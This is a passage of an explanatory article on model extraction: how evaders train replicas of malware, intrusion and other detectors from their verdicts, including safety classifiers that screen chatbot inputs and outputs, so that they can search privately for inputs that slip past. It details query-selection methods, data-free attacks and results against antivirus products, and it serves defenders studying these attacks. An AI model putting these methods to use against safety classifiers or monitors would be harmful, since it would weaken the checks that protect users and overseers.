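# Protecting detection models from theft and replication

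## What can be stolen from a detector, and why an evader wants it

A detection model, or detector, is a trained classifier that labels an input as wanted or unwanted. Antivirus products use detectors to flag malicious files, mail providers use them to filter spam, and banks use them to stop fraudulent payments. Other detectors look for intruders in network traffic or for forged images, voices or video. AI companies use one classifier to check what a user sends to a chatbot and another to check the chatbot's answer before it is sent, and either can block an exchange that looks like misuse. The US standards institute NIST (2025) cites evasion attacks on detectors of malware, malicious PDF files, malicious Android apps and network intrusions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and describes the protections against misuse of generative AI as a further target.

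An evader, meaning anyone trying to get an unwanted input past a detector, can keep altering a file until it passes. Each attempt on the live system gives the defender a chance to notice, but an evader with a private copy can make thousands of attempts unseen. Owners therefore have a security reason to prevent copying as well as a commercial one.

Much of a typical detector is already public. Its design comes from published papers and open-source libraries, and a competent attacker can often rebuild the architecture from those, so it is not obvious what is left to protect. Cryptographers long ago answered a similar question with Kerckhoffs's principle, under which only a replaceable key has to stay secret, but most detectors have no such key.

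### The parts of a detector

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a malware classifier that evaluates files without running them. Its code and the data behind it are also published, which makes it convenient to analyze.

The first step turns the file into a list of 2,568 numbers, its features. Some describe any file: its size, how random its bytes look, and how often each byte value occurs. Others count matches for 76 strings or text patterns, record the headers of a Windows program and the details of its digital signature, or log errors when software tries to parse the file. An evader who has this list knows which properties of a file are worth changing. The list also shows which differences between files the detector misses, since two files with the same 2,568 numbers always get the same verdict.

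Those numbers go into 500 decision trees, built with the open-source library LightGBM. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on single features and ends in one of at most 64 leaves. The type of model, its size and the inputs it takes make up its architecture. Joyce and colleagues took the settings unchanged from the benchmark classifier of an older dataset, SOREL-20M, so an attacker could have guessed them correctly without a leak. Knowing the architecture helps an evader choose a method. Some attacks follow a model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input move the score fastest. According to *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), these attacks work better on neural networks than on trees.

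The parameters are the values set by training, which include the feature used in each test, the test's cut-off, and the amount each leaf adds to the file's score. A model with 500 trees of up to 64 leaves has at most 32,000 leaf values. Anyone who has the parameters and the features can compute any file's score on an ordinary computer and trace which test results must change to lower it.

A detector flags a file when its score reaches a chosen threshold. Joyce and colleagues report that the classifier catches 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless file in a hundred. On their test set of 303,000 harmless and 303,000 malicious files, that is about 3,000 false alarms and 16,700 missed pieces of malware. Many malware detectors have to keep false positives below 0.1%, which requires a higher threshold and leads to more misses. An evader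 who knows the threshold can tell how far a file's score has to fall before the file passes.

The last target is the training data, 2,626,000 files collected over 52 weeks. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. Someone who holds this data can train a similar classifier. They can also see which kinds of files have few examples, which helps an evader because the classifier does worse on malware from families missing from its training set.

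How much each part helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov tried to measure this in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, using PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files for maliciousness. PDFrate's makers had published descriptions of 135 of its 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov padded 100 malicious PDFs with dummy content that PDF readers ignore but the feature extractor counts. They could set about a sixth of the features freely and only increase another sixth, and this alone lowered the median score from almost 100% to about 33%. Also knowing the type of classifier and having its training data lowered the median only a little further, to about 28%.

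Knowing the feature list accounted for most of the attacker's success against PDFrate. Šrndić and Laskov did not test an attacker who didn't know the features, because they knew of no good technique for that case, so their experiment does not measure how much protection a secret feature list would give. They also judged that knowing the algorithm is of little use to an attacker without data to train it on, and later work has tended to support the view that architecture matters less than data.

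### Copy first, then search

An evader who wants to work in private needs a replica, a model they control that imitates the detector (also called a surrogate, substitute or proxy). The first stage of the attack is getting the replica, and the second is a search. The evader takes a working piece of malware, changes something that does not break it, runs the result through the replica, keeps the change if the score falls, and repeats until the file passes. The evader sends nothing to the real target until then.

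The second stage leaves nothing in the defender's logs, because the attacker runs the search on their own machine. The defender receives only the final file, which the detector labels harmless if the attack works. Šrndić and Laskov preferred this offline evasion to probing the live service because probes may give the attacker away. A defender might notice something earlier, while the attacker is still building the replica, but only if that step involves contact with the detector. The attacker's risk is that the final file evades the replica but not the original detector. Researchers call it "transfer" when a file made to evade the replica also evades the original, and without it the search is wasted.

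MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit, lists the first stage as a separate technique, "Create Proxy AI Model". The July 2026 version gives three variants. An attacker can train a proxy from gathered materials similar to the target's, such as datasets, architectures and pre-trained models, query the target many times and use its answers as training labels, or use an off-the-shelf model as a stand-in. In a separate entry on verifying an attack with an offline copy, MITRE warns that such tests are hard to detect and that an attack tested successfully once may work against many devices running the same model.

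MITRE observes in another entry that organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it further on proprietary data, and that an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic proxy. The EMBER2024 classifier uses an open-source architecture. A company that trained the same kind of tree model on its own files would have only its data, parameters and threshold left to hide.

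There is good evidence that criminals value private testing. In May 2025 the Netherlands Police, working with US and Finnish authorities, took down AVCheck, one of the largest services on which malware authors could check whether antivirus programs would catch their work. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* reported that users could scan files with many security tools without alerting antivirus companies. In heise's *Operation Endgame*, the malware expert Andreas Marx contrasted AVCheck with VirusTotal, which also scans files with many products but shares what it learns about new malware. He said AVCheck served only to keep malware undetected. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, described a companion trade in "crypting" software, which disguises malware from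 antivirus programs. A customer could disguise a file, test it, and repeat the process until nothing flagged it.

AVCheck's customers didn't have to train a model, though, because the service scanned with existing antivirus engines. The takedown is evidence of demand for the second stage, but it is little evidence of how often criminals use machine learning to build replicas. MITRE gives none of the proxy variants its "Realized" grade, which is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. It rates the first two "Demonstrated" and the stand-in variant only "Feasible".

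### The evader and the rival

The reason for copying a model determines what counts as a good copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates theft, in which a rival wants a working product without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, in which an attacker wants to prepare another attack, such as evasion. A rival is glad if the copy turns out better than the original, but an evader needs it to make the same mistakes, because those are what the evader exploits.

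Two measures capture the difference. Write f for the detector, r for the replica, and x₁ to x_N for N test inputs with true labels y₁ to y_N. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give definitions that come to this:

Accuracy = (number of inputs where r(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

Agreement = (number of inputs where r(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

Most papers call a replica's agreement with the detector its fidelity. Suppose a detector classifies 95 of 100 files correctly. A replica that classifies all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% and an agreement of 95%. A replica that repeats every verdict, including the five errors, has an accuracy of 95% and an agreement of 100%. The rival would pick the first replica, but the evader would pick the second, because any malicious file among those five errors gets past the detector.

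The accuracy of a detector and its replica only loosely limits how often they agree. With two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If both are 95% accurate, they may make the same mistakes and agree on every input, or make entirely separate mistakes and agree on 90%. An evader therefore learns little about how often they agree from hearing that the replica is as accurate as the original.

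A high agreement figure can also mislead. If a detector flags one input in a hundred, a useless replica that labels everything harmless agrees with it 99% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues define agreement relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, and point out that an attacker preparing evasions cares about altered inputs rather than ordinary ones. Most published figures come from outside security. Of the 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour that Oliynyk and colleagues gathered, 47 attack image classifiers.

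### What the attacker can see and know

A hard label is a detector's verdict, "malicious" or "harmless", and a score is the number that verdict is based on, such as a probability of 0.93. An attacker can learn more from scores. If a change to a file moves the score from 0.93 to 0.88, the attacker knows that the change helped. With hard labels, the answer is "malicious" both times, and the attacker learns something only when the verdict changes.

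Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of classifier output: the top label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw values (logits) from which the model computes its probabilities. For a detector with two labels, the middle three levels are equivalent, because the two probabilities add up to one and either can be calculated from the other. PDFrate returned a score, but antivirus engines usually return only a verdict, which *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) describes as a severe loss of information for anyone trying to copy them. The same paper reports that earlier attackers had still used such verdicts to build replicas that agreed closely with real antivirus software.

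Security researchers classify attackers by what they know: "white-box" attackers have full knowledge, "black-box" attackers have little or none, and "gray-box" attackers fall anywhere in between. NIST's gray-box examples include an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and one who knows the feature representation and has data distributed like the training set. NIST singles out feature knowledge as important in cybersecurity and finance, where a separate step extracts features before the model uses them.

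| Level | What the attacker has | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Features, architecture, parameters and threshold | Nothing that affects the verdict |
| Part of the design | For example the features, the architecture and similar data | Parameters, usually the threshold |
| Scores | A number for each input submitted | The inside of the detector |
| Verdicts only | A hard label for each input submitted | The inside, and how close an input came to passing |
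| No verdicts | General expertise about such detectors | The inside and the answers |

Real attackers often fit more than one row of the table. For example, an attacker may know the architecture from a paper, see only the detector's verdicts, and have a query budget (the number of inputs the detector will judge for them) of a few hundred.

The bottom row is a common position for someone facing an intrusion detector inside a company network. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* explains that the alerts go to an administrator's console, which the intruder normally can't see. However, if the detector feeds a system that blocks traffic automatically, the intruder can infer the verdict from which connections fail. The intruder may also get into the console, though this is unlikely. If the company uses a commercial product, a well-funded attacker can buy the same one and query it without limit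 in a laboratory. Even an intruder with no feedback can guess some of the features, since such detectors all work from network packets or summaries of them.

Where an attacker falls in the table depends partly on what the defender chooses to keep secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies the model that routes attachments within Gmail's malware scanning. It first considers an attacker who has the exact deployed parameters, then one from whom the defender keeps a fairly small set of secrets. These secrets do not prevent every attack, and the attacker can still query the deployed system.

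A replica undoes much of that effort, because its holder has full access to something that behaves like the detector. NIST accordingly treats the extraction of a model as often a step towards other attacks, and expects that preventing it would also blunt those that depend on knowing the architecture and weights. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that an extracted model can help an attacker to recover training data, which for a detector may be the part its owner most wants to keep. An attacker can get hold of a replica in several ways:

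- train it on the detector's own answers;
- build it from a known architecture and data similar to the detector's;
- solve for the exact parameters of a known architecture;
- take the model out of a product that contains it;
- read it from hardware through a side channel, such as the timing, power draw or electromagnetic emissions of the computation;
- steal the stored parameters, code or training data from the owner.

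## Training a replica on the detector's own answers

The most studied way to get a replica is to send the detector inputs, record its verdicts, and train a new model on both. An attacker can do this without knowing the detector's architecture or parameters. They do need inputs to send, and each one uses part of the query budget, so researchers have mostly worked on training better replicas with fewer queries.

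### Choosing which inputs to send

Active learning is a machine-learning method for cases where unlabelled examples are plentiful but labels are expensive. Instead of labelling everything, a person labels only the examples that the half-trained model is likely to gain most from. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, turned this into an attack by putting the target model in the place of the person. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, applied it to malware detectors. With a budget of 25,000 queries, their attack ran as follows:

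1. The attacker collects a pool of unlabelled files, in this case about 200,000.
2. The attacker sends the detector 5,000 files picked at random and sets the verdicts aside for checking the replica during training.
3. The attacker sends another 2,500 random files and trains a first replica on those verdicts.
4. The attacker runs the replica on the rest of the pool, which costs no queries, and picks the 1,750 files whose labels it is least certain about.
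5. The attacker sends those files to the detector, adds the verdicts to the training set, and trains a new replica from scratch.
6. The attacker repeats steps 4 and 5 until ten rounds have used up the remaining 17,500 queries.

The usual measure of uncertainty in step 4 is entropy. If the replica gives an input x the probabilities p₁ to p_k for the k possible labels, its entropy is

H(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k)

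and the attacker sends the inputs with the highest values. A malware detector has only two labels, so with p as the replica's probability that a file is malicious, the formula becomes

H(x) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, this is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. The rule therefore picks the files with p closest to 0.5. The attacker can already guess the verdict on a file with p at 0.99, and would learn little by querying it.

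The rule may select files that are near-copies of one another, in which case the attacker spends many queries on the same information. To avoid this, Rigaki and Garcia took the 10,000 most uncertain files, sorted them into clusters of similar files, and sent only the file at the centre of each cluster. The rule also assumes that the verdict changes at 0.5, but a detector that has to avoid false positives may use a much higher threshold. One of Rigaki and Garcia's replicas needed a threshold above 0.99 to keep false positives at 1%, so the files near 0.5 were not its borderline cases.

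Choosing the queries usually helps, but the size of the gain varies a lot. Pal and colleagues attacked six image and text classifiers, and on each one at least one other rule matched or beat random selection. The gains were often small. On a classifier of traffic signs, 30,000 random queries gave 83.84% agreement and the best rule gave 86.71%. Rigaki and Garcia saw a larger effect on an open malware classifier, where the entropy rule raised one replica's agreement from 90.76% to 97.33% with 25,000 queries. Sending all 200,000 files in the pool gave only 95.85%. With 4,000 queries, however, the same rule sometimes lowered agreement. For one type of replica of an antivirus product, agreement fell from 92.40% to 87.63%.

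The pool doesn't need labels, and it doesn't always need to resemble the detector's normal inputs. Pal and colleagues used public photographs to copy a classifier of handwritten digits, and reached 98.18% agreement with 30,000 queries. Random noise was much less useful. They sent 100,000 noise images to a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and the replica agreed with it 10.62% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The classifier had rarely given noise images many of its labels, so the replica couldn't learn those labels. Similarly, if a malware detector called every random file harmless, a replica trained on those answers would learn nothing about malware.

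### Attacks that generate their own queries

An attacker with no suitable pool of inputs can try to generate one. In these data-free attacks, as Wang and Luan describe them, the attacker keeps adjusting artificial inputs in response to the target's answers.

A common design trains a generator and a replica together. The generator turns random numbers into inputs, which the attacker runs through both the target and the replica. The attacker then trains the replica to match the target's answers, and trains the generator to produce inputs on which the two models disagree. As the replica improves, the generator has to produce new inputs on which the replica still doesn't match the target.

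Training the generator is difficult because the attacker needs the target's gradient to know how to change an input so that disagreement rises, and a remote service doesn't reveal it. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) estimates the gradient by moving each input a tiny distance in a random direction and measuring how the target's scores change. This does not work well with hard labels, since a tiny change almost never alters the verdict. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) instead uses the replica's gradient in place of the target's, which becomes more reasonable as the two models grow alike.

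These attacks have needed millions of queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* used a budget of 2 million to copy a classifier of house numbers and 20 million for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With hard labels only, *CaBaGe* (2024) needed 6.32 million queries on CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy of an earlier attack, 21% fewer than that attack had used. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this was more than 120 queries per image. At 10,000 queries a day, the attack would take 21 months. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found that most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and that those using millions were largely data-free.

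More recent attacks need far fewer queries because they start with a generator that already works. *DiMEx* (2026) notes that an untrained generator produces pure noise, so the attacker's first queries are mostly wasted. It starts with a pretrained diffusion model, the kind that makes pictures from text prompts, and assumes a limit typically below 100,000 queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) used a similar source of images and a limit of 5,000 hard labels for CIFAR-10. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, generated images with Stable Diffusion and used at most 45,000 label-only queries. They report results comparable to those of earlier data-free attacks that needed about a hundred times as many.

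"Data-free" is a loose term here, because the diffusion model was trained on a vast number of real pictures. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues accept the term as long as the replica itself trains on no real data, but note that the attacker still uses real data indirectly. They also warn that pretrained models are not equally available outside image classification.

That matters for detectors, because many of them don't take images. Malware classifiers such as those in EMBER2024 take lists of features, and most published data-free attacks were not designed for such input. *First to Possess His Statistics* (2021), an early attempt to extract models of tabular data, found that techniques for speeding up training on images and text are hard to apply to tables. *TabKD* (2026) notes that the columns of a table hold different kinds of values, and that tree ensembles, which many detectors use,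 have no gradient for an attack to follow. According to *TabKD*, an earlier attack designed for trees tends to get stuck producing a narrow range of inputs when there are many features.

Malware brings a further problem, because the attacker has to submit a file and can't simply write down a list of features and turn it into one. Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, explains that one change to a file may alter several features at once, and that making new malware that still works is much harder than, say, rotating a photograph. Attackers have therefore relied on real files, which are not especially hard to find. Rigaki and Garcia got about 20,000 harmless ones by installing Windows and well-known programs on clean virtual machines.

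### Copying malware classifiers and antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia's study was the first broad comparison of ways to copy malware detectors. They attacked three open classifiers, all of which use a set of 2,381 features that preceded EMBER2024's. One was the tree ensemble published with the Ember 2018 dataset. The other two, a tree ensemble and a neural network, came with SOREL-20M, a dataset of 20 million files. The classifiers could have returned scores, but Rigaki and Garcia used only hard labels, to match what antivirus products return.

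Rigaki and Garcia also attacked four commercial antivirus products, which they called AV1 to AV4. All four were among the top-rated products for home users, and their makers said publicly that the products used machine learning. Rigaki and Garcia didn't know the features or the training data, and they couldn't separate the machine learning from the other parts of each product, such as signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known malware. They installed the products on virtual machines, disconnected the machines from the internet, and used a program to submit files for scanning. They sent each product 4,000 files from a pool of about 140,000, in four rounds after the initial random files.

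They compared four types of replica:

- a plain neural network with four main layers;
- a tree ensemble similar to the Ember classifier;
- a neural network that receives each file's true label as an extra input, alongside its features;
- the plain network again, trained on additional labelled data that the attacker never sends to the target.

The third type of network takes as input whether each file is malicious, which an attacker usually knows about their own files. It needs this information to predict when the detector will be wrong, so it can't serve as a malware detector itself.

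The last type deals with a practical problem. An antivirus product has to receive an actual file, while some of the largest public datasets contain only lists of features, at least for harmless files. Those lists are no use as queries, but a replica can still learn from them. During training, Rigaki and Garcia minimized

0.8 × (average loss on the detector's verdicts) + 0.2 × (average loss on the extra data)

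where loss measures how far the replica's output is from the label. The extra files far outnumbered the verdicts, so this weighting stopped them from drowning out what the detector had said.

The table gives each replica's agreement with its target when the attacker picked queries by the clustering rule. It also gives the target's own accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Plain network | Tree ensemble | Network given true labels | Network with extra data |
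|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember trees | 96.50 | 90.13 | 97.24 | 97.83 | 93.39 |
| SOREL trees | 98.86 | 97.74 | 98.92 | 99.11 | 97.33 |
| SOREL network | 98.68 | 98.17 | 98.67 | 98.72 | 98.36 |
| AV1 | 98.20 | 78.02 | 90.59 | 84.63 | 97.37 |
| AV2 | 99.94 | 79.78 | 95.38 | 98.40 | 98.97 |
| AV3 | 99.47 | 74.22 | 88.94 | 91.63 | 98.25 |
| AV4 | 96.91 | 65.03 | 90.36 | 87.24 | 96.93 |

The open classifiers were easy to copy. The network given true labels did best on all three. It peaked after about 13,000 queries, although the Ember classifier was trained on 600,000 files and the SOREL ones on many more. Agreement was lower when Rigaki and Garcia drew the pool from a different dataset than the target's.

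Extra data made the largest difference on the antivirus products. The plain network agreed with AV1 on 78.02% of the test files, not much better than a replica that called every file malicious, which would have agreed on the roughly 70% that AV1 flagged. Adding labelled data from Ember raised agreement to 97.37% with no extra queries. The improvement was as large or larger on AV3 and AV4.

This suggests that secrecy does little to protect a vendor's detector. The attacker knew nothing about how these products worked inside, yet 4,000 verdicts were enough to imitate them on about 97% or more of the test files. Vendors couldn't have noticed the queries because the products were offline. The test was fairly easy, though, because the malware came from only ten families.

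### Comparing the replica with the true labels

Agreement of 97% is less impressive than it seems if the target is nearly always right. The Ember classifier labels 96.5% of its test set correctly, so a "replica" that ignored the classifier and returned every file's true label would agree with it 96.5% of the time. Rigaki and Garcia's best replica reached 97.83%, an improvement of 1.33 percentage points, or about 2,700 files out of 200,000. That replica also received each file's true label as an input, so it could have reached 96.5% by returning that label.

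The imaginary replica would be useless to an evader. It labels all malware as malicious, so a search for malware that gets past it would never succeed. A score near 96.5% is therefore no evidence that a real replica would help an evader.

The antivirus results look worse on this test. For AV1, AV2 and AV3, the true labels agree with the product more often than any replica trained on 4,000 verdicts does, whichever rule picked the queries. For AV4 the two are practically level, at 96.91% and 96.93%. (AV2's accuracy may be slightly overstated, since its reported detection and false positive rates imply about 99.8%, but its best replica reached only 99.00%.)

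It is possible to go further and work out how many of the target's mistakes a replica repeats. Write e for the target's error rate, r for the replica's error rate and d for the rate at which they disagree, which with two labels means that exactly one of them is wrong. Then the share of files that both get wrong is

s = (e + r − d) / 2

and s / e is the fraction of the target's mistakes that the replica repeats. Rigaki and Garcia published the numbers needed for this calculation, and for the clustering rule they give the following results.

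| Target and replica | Target's errors (e) | Replica's errors (r) | Disagreement (d) | Shared errors (s) | Target's mistakes repeated (s / e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember, network given true labels | 3.50% | 1.98% | 2.17% | 1.66% | 47% |
| Ember, tree ensemble | 3.50% | 4.40% | 2.76% | 2.57% | 73% |
| AV1, network with extra data | 1.80% | 0.89% | 2.63% | 0.03% | 2% |
| AV3, network with extra data | 0.53% | 1.38% | 1.75% | 0.08% | 15% |
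| AV4, network with extra data | 3.09% | 2.02% | 3.07% | 1.02% | 33% |

AV1 raised no false alarms on the test set, so its roughly 770 errors were all malware that it missed. The replica missed only around a dozen of those files. It was more accurate than AV1, at 99.11% against 98.20%, but an evader who used it to look for AV1's existing blind spots would find almost none of them.

The Ember rows show that a replica with higher agreement can be less useful to an evader. The tree ensemble agreed with the target less often than the network given true labels did, yet it repeated far more of the target's mistakes. It also made more mistakes of its own, so an evader using it would pursue weaknesses that the target doesn't have. The last column has to be read together with the replica's error rate, because a replica that misses a lot of malware will repeat many of the target's misses by chance.

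These numbers also affect how to interpret the replica's jump from 78% to 97% agreement with AV1. The extra data Rigaki and Garcia added carried true labels and no information about AV1. With it, the replica's accuracy rose from 78.47% to 99.11%, about as much as its agreement did. The simplest explanation is that the replica became good at recognizing malware, and agreed with AV1 because AV1 is good at it too. Labelling the whole pool of 140,000 files with AV1's verdicts gave slightly lower agreement, at 96.67%. A network trained on the extra data alone would show how much the 4,000 queries had contributed, but the published agreement figures don't include one.

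Later work on images supports this. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained replicas in 180 configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, and found that replicas reproduced the targets' correct answers much better than their mistakes. A target's accuracy therefore limits how closely a replica can agree with it, and more accurate targets are easier to copy when success is measured by agreement. Rigaki and Garcia had also found that the SOREL classifiers, which were more accurate than Ember's, were slightly easier to copy. Replicas probably reproduce correct answers better because they can learn them from many sources, while a detector's mistakes are few and irregular. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report a replica's agreement with its target together with the accuracy of both.

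### What many more queries can buy

Verdicts can reveal a detector's mistakes. *Breaking the Black Box* tested replicas of 11 antivirus products in 2026, with far more data. The training set for each product held about 201,000 files, half of them malicious, and the malware in the collection came from 605 families. The two types of network that had done best for Rigaki and Garcia reached average agreements of 94.67% (with extra data) and 94.50% (given true labels). A new type of replica, which also learns which parts of a file the verdict depends on, reached 97.43%.

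The products were right on 91.46% of the test files on average, so all three replicas matched the products' answers more often than the true labels did. The formula above implies that the new replica repeated about 87% of the products' mistakes. The older types repeated similar shares, but made about three times as many mistakes of their own as the new replica.

Two weak products account for part of this. One was right on only 66% of the test files and the other on 84%, so a replica can easily agree with them more often than the true labels do. For the other nine products, the true labels match the products' answers 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than either older replica does. The new replica matches them 97.6% of the time, so it is the only one of the three that passes the baseline check. It also repeats nearly four-fifths of the products' mistakes, and the older replicas repeat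 many of them too.

The number of verdicts is an obvious possible cause of the large difference from AV1, but the choice of test files could also contribute. Rigaki and Garcia tested their replicas on newer files than they had trained them on, while *Breaking the Black Box* split its files by type of malware. Its test files may therefore have closely resembled some of its training files, which would make the products' mistakes easier to predict.

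The new replica also took many queries to train. Besides a verdict on every file, it needed an average of 67 queries for each piece of malware, or nearly 7 million per product over the training set, as many as a data-free attack on images. The products ran on the researchers' own machines and did not limit queries during the subscription, so the attack mostly required computing time. An attacker who had to send the same queries to a vendor's server would face a bill, a rate limit, or a greater risk of being noticed.

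Updates to the products reduced the replicas' agreement with them only slowly. The researchers followed seven of the products for seven months, and the new replica's average agreement fell from 97.53% to 95.94%. An attacker who pays for millions of queries could therefore use the replica for some time, at least against the static scanning that the study covered.

However, all these agreement figures come from ordinary files. When Rigaki and Garcia tested altered malware, files altered to fool a replica got past the original detector less often than files altered to fool the original directly.

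## How much it helps to know the architecture or the training data

Rigaki and Garcia copied four antivirus products without knowing their architecture or training data. An attacker who knows either might do better, and a defender who can't hide everything needs to know which helps the attacker more. Comparing results across papers doesn't show which, because the attacks usually differ in several ways at once. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues systematically varied the conditions against the same targets. They found that data mattered most, followed by the training recipe, especially whether a model starts from pretrained weights. Architecture mattered least.

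### Changing one condition at a time

The three CIFAR-10 classifiers under attack were SimpleNet, a small network with about 5 million parameters, and two versions of ResNet-34, a widely used design with about 21 million. Oliynyk and colleagues trained one ResNet-34 from random weights and the other from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. SimpleNet labelled 91.76% of the test images correctly, the ResNet-34 trained from random weights 93.61%, and the pretrained one 97.14%.

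The attacker saw only hard labels. The 180 attacks on each target covered every combination of three replica architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (a harder set with the same ten classes), or from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the replicas agreed with the scratch-trained ResNet-34 when the attacker picked queries at random.

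| Replica | Images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 78.74 | 90.51 | 93.50 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.50 | 91.01 | 93.40 |
| SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 | 51.01 | 81.05 | 91.41 |
| ResNet-18 | CINIC-10 | 71.49 | 84.69 | 89.64 |
| ResNet-18 | Generated | 66.32 | 73.40 | 77.28 |

Using the target's own architecture, ResNet-34, barely helped the attacker. The smaller ResNet-18 did better with few queries and was only 0.1 points behind with 45,000. SimpleNet did worse, but the comparison isn't fair because it was trained from scratch, while both ResNet replicas started from ImageNet weights. This pretraining probably explains much of the 31-point difference at 1,000 queries, which shrank to two points at 45,000.

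An attacker who knew the target was a SimpleNet and copied that architecture would have ended up with the worst of the three replicas. With 45,000 queries, the SimpleNet replica reached 90.61% agreement with the target, compared with 91.71% for ResNet-18 and 91.95% for ResNet-34.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend matching the replica's architecture to the attacker's data. Most of the more than ten earlier papers on the choice of architecture concluded that the replica should be at least as complex as the target, but Oliynyk and colleagues argue against comparing it with the target, which may be larger than its task requires. An attacker with some correctly labelled data can train several candidate designs on it and see which learns the task best, without querying the target.

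Changing the data made a much larger difference. With the same ResNet-18 replica and 45,000 queries, agreement fell by about four points when the attacker used CINIC-10 and by 16 with generated images. A replica trained on 1,000 images from the target's own training set was better than one trained on 45,000 generated images. Using active learning to choose the queries recovered only part of the loss, raising agreement from 73.40% to 78.55% with 10,000 generated images.

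An attacker without the original data also has trouble judging how closely a replica matches the target, so one planning evasion could trust a poor replica or discard a good one. Oliynyk and colleagues had the attacker hold back 5,000 images to test each replica. On held-back generated images, the ResNet-18 replica agreed with the target 92.94% of the time, but its true agreement was only 77.28%. With CINIC-10 images, the attacker would have measured 77.88% for a replica whose true agreement was 89.64%.

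Access to the training data can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the CIFAR-10 training images without their labels and trained the replica with MixMatch, which also learns from images the attacker never sends to the target. With 250 queries that returned scores, the replica agreed with the target 88.79% of the time, compared with 87.37% for ordinary training on 4,000 queries.

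### Pretrained weights and the case for matching the architecture

Comparing the two ResNet-34 targets shows the effect of the training recipe most clearly, because they share an architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked both with a SimpleNet replica trained from scratch on 45,000 generated images. Its predictions matched those of the scratch-trained target on 68.34% of the test images and those of the pretrained target on 51.01%. When the replica was trained on the original images instead, the difference was about one percentage point. A mismatched recipe therefore lowers agreement most when the attacker's data is also poor.

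Replicas that started from ImageNet weights copied the pretrained target more successfully. With 45,000 original images, the ResNet-34 replica agreed with the target 96.84% of the time and the ResNet-18 replica 95.44%. This is partly because this target was more accurate. The experiment doesn't isolate how much pretraining helps the attacker, because no replica architecture was tested both with and without it. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a large benefit, but the pretraining images in that study overlapped with the target's training data.

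Some evidence suggests that architecture matters more than this. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence against copying, reports data-free attacks on a ResNet-34 that used 20 million queries and the target's scores. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 replica reached an accuracy of 87.36%, while replicas from two other families of image network, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, reached 75.23% and 73.89%. In a further test with a target of each of the three designs, the replica with the matching design was always the most accurate, which suggests that ResNet-18's lead was not just due to its being easier to train in this way.

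These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how many of the target's mistakes the replicas shared. The differences are still large, possibly because artificial queries leave much of the target's behaviour undetermined and a replica of the same design tends to fill in the rest similarly. Matching the architecture didn't help with Stable Diffusion's more realistic images, though. On those, a pretrained ResNet-34 replica agreed with the SimpleNet target 80.88% of the time, compared with 68.35% for a SimpleNet replica. Knowing the architecture is probably most useful to an attacker who has neither suitable data nor a pretrained model.

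The choice of architecture can also affect a replica's agreement with the target more than its accuracy. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) copied models pretrained on graphs, which are data about items and the links between them. Compact replicas often matched the target's accuracy, but a larger type called GPS reproduced its decisions best. A compact replica could therefore be enough for a rival, but someone trying to evade the target would have a reason to try GPS.

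### Why replicas miss the target's mistakes

Oliynyk and colleagues put figures on the gap between how well replicas copy a target's correct verdicts and how well they copy its mistakes. Write A for the target's accuracy, F for the replica's agreement with it, and J for the share of inputs that both label correctly. Then

Share of correct verdicts reproduced = J / A

Share of mistakes reproduced = (F − J) / (1 − A)

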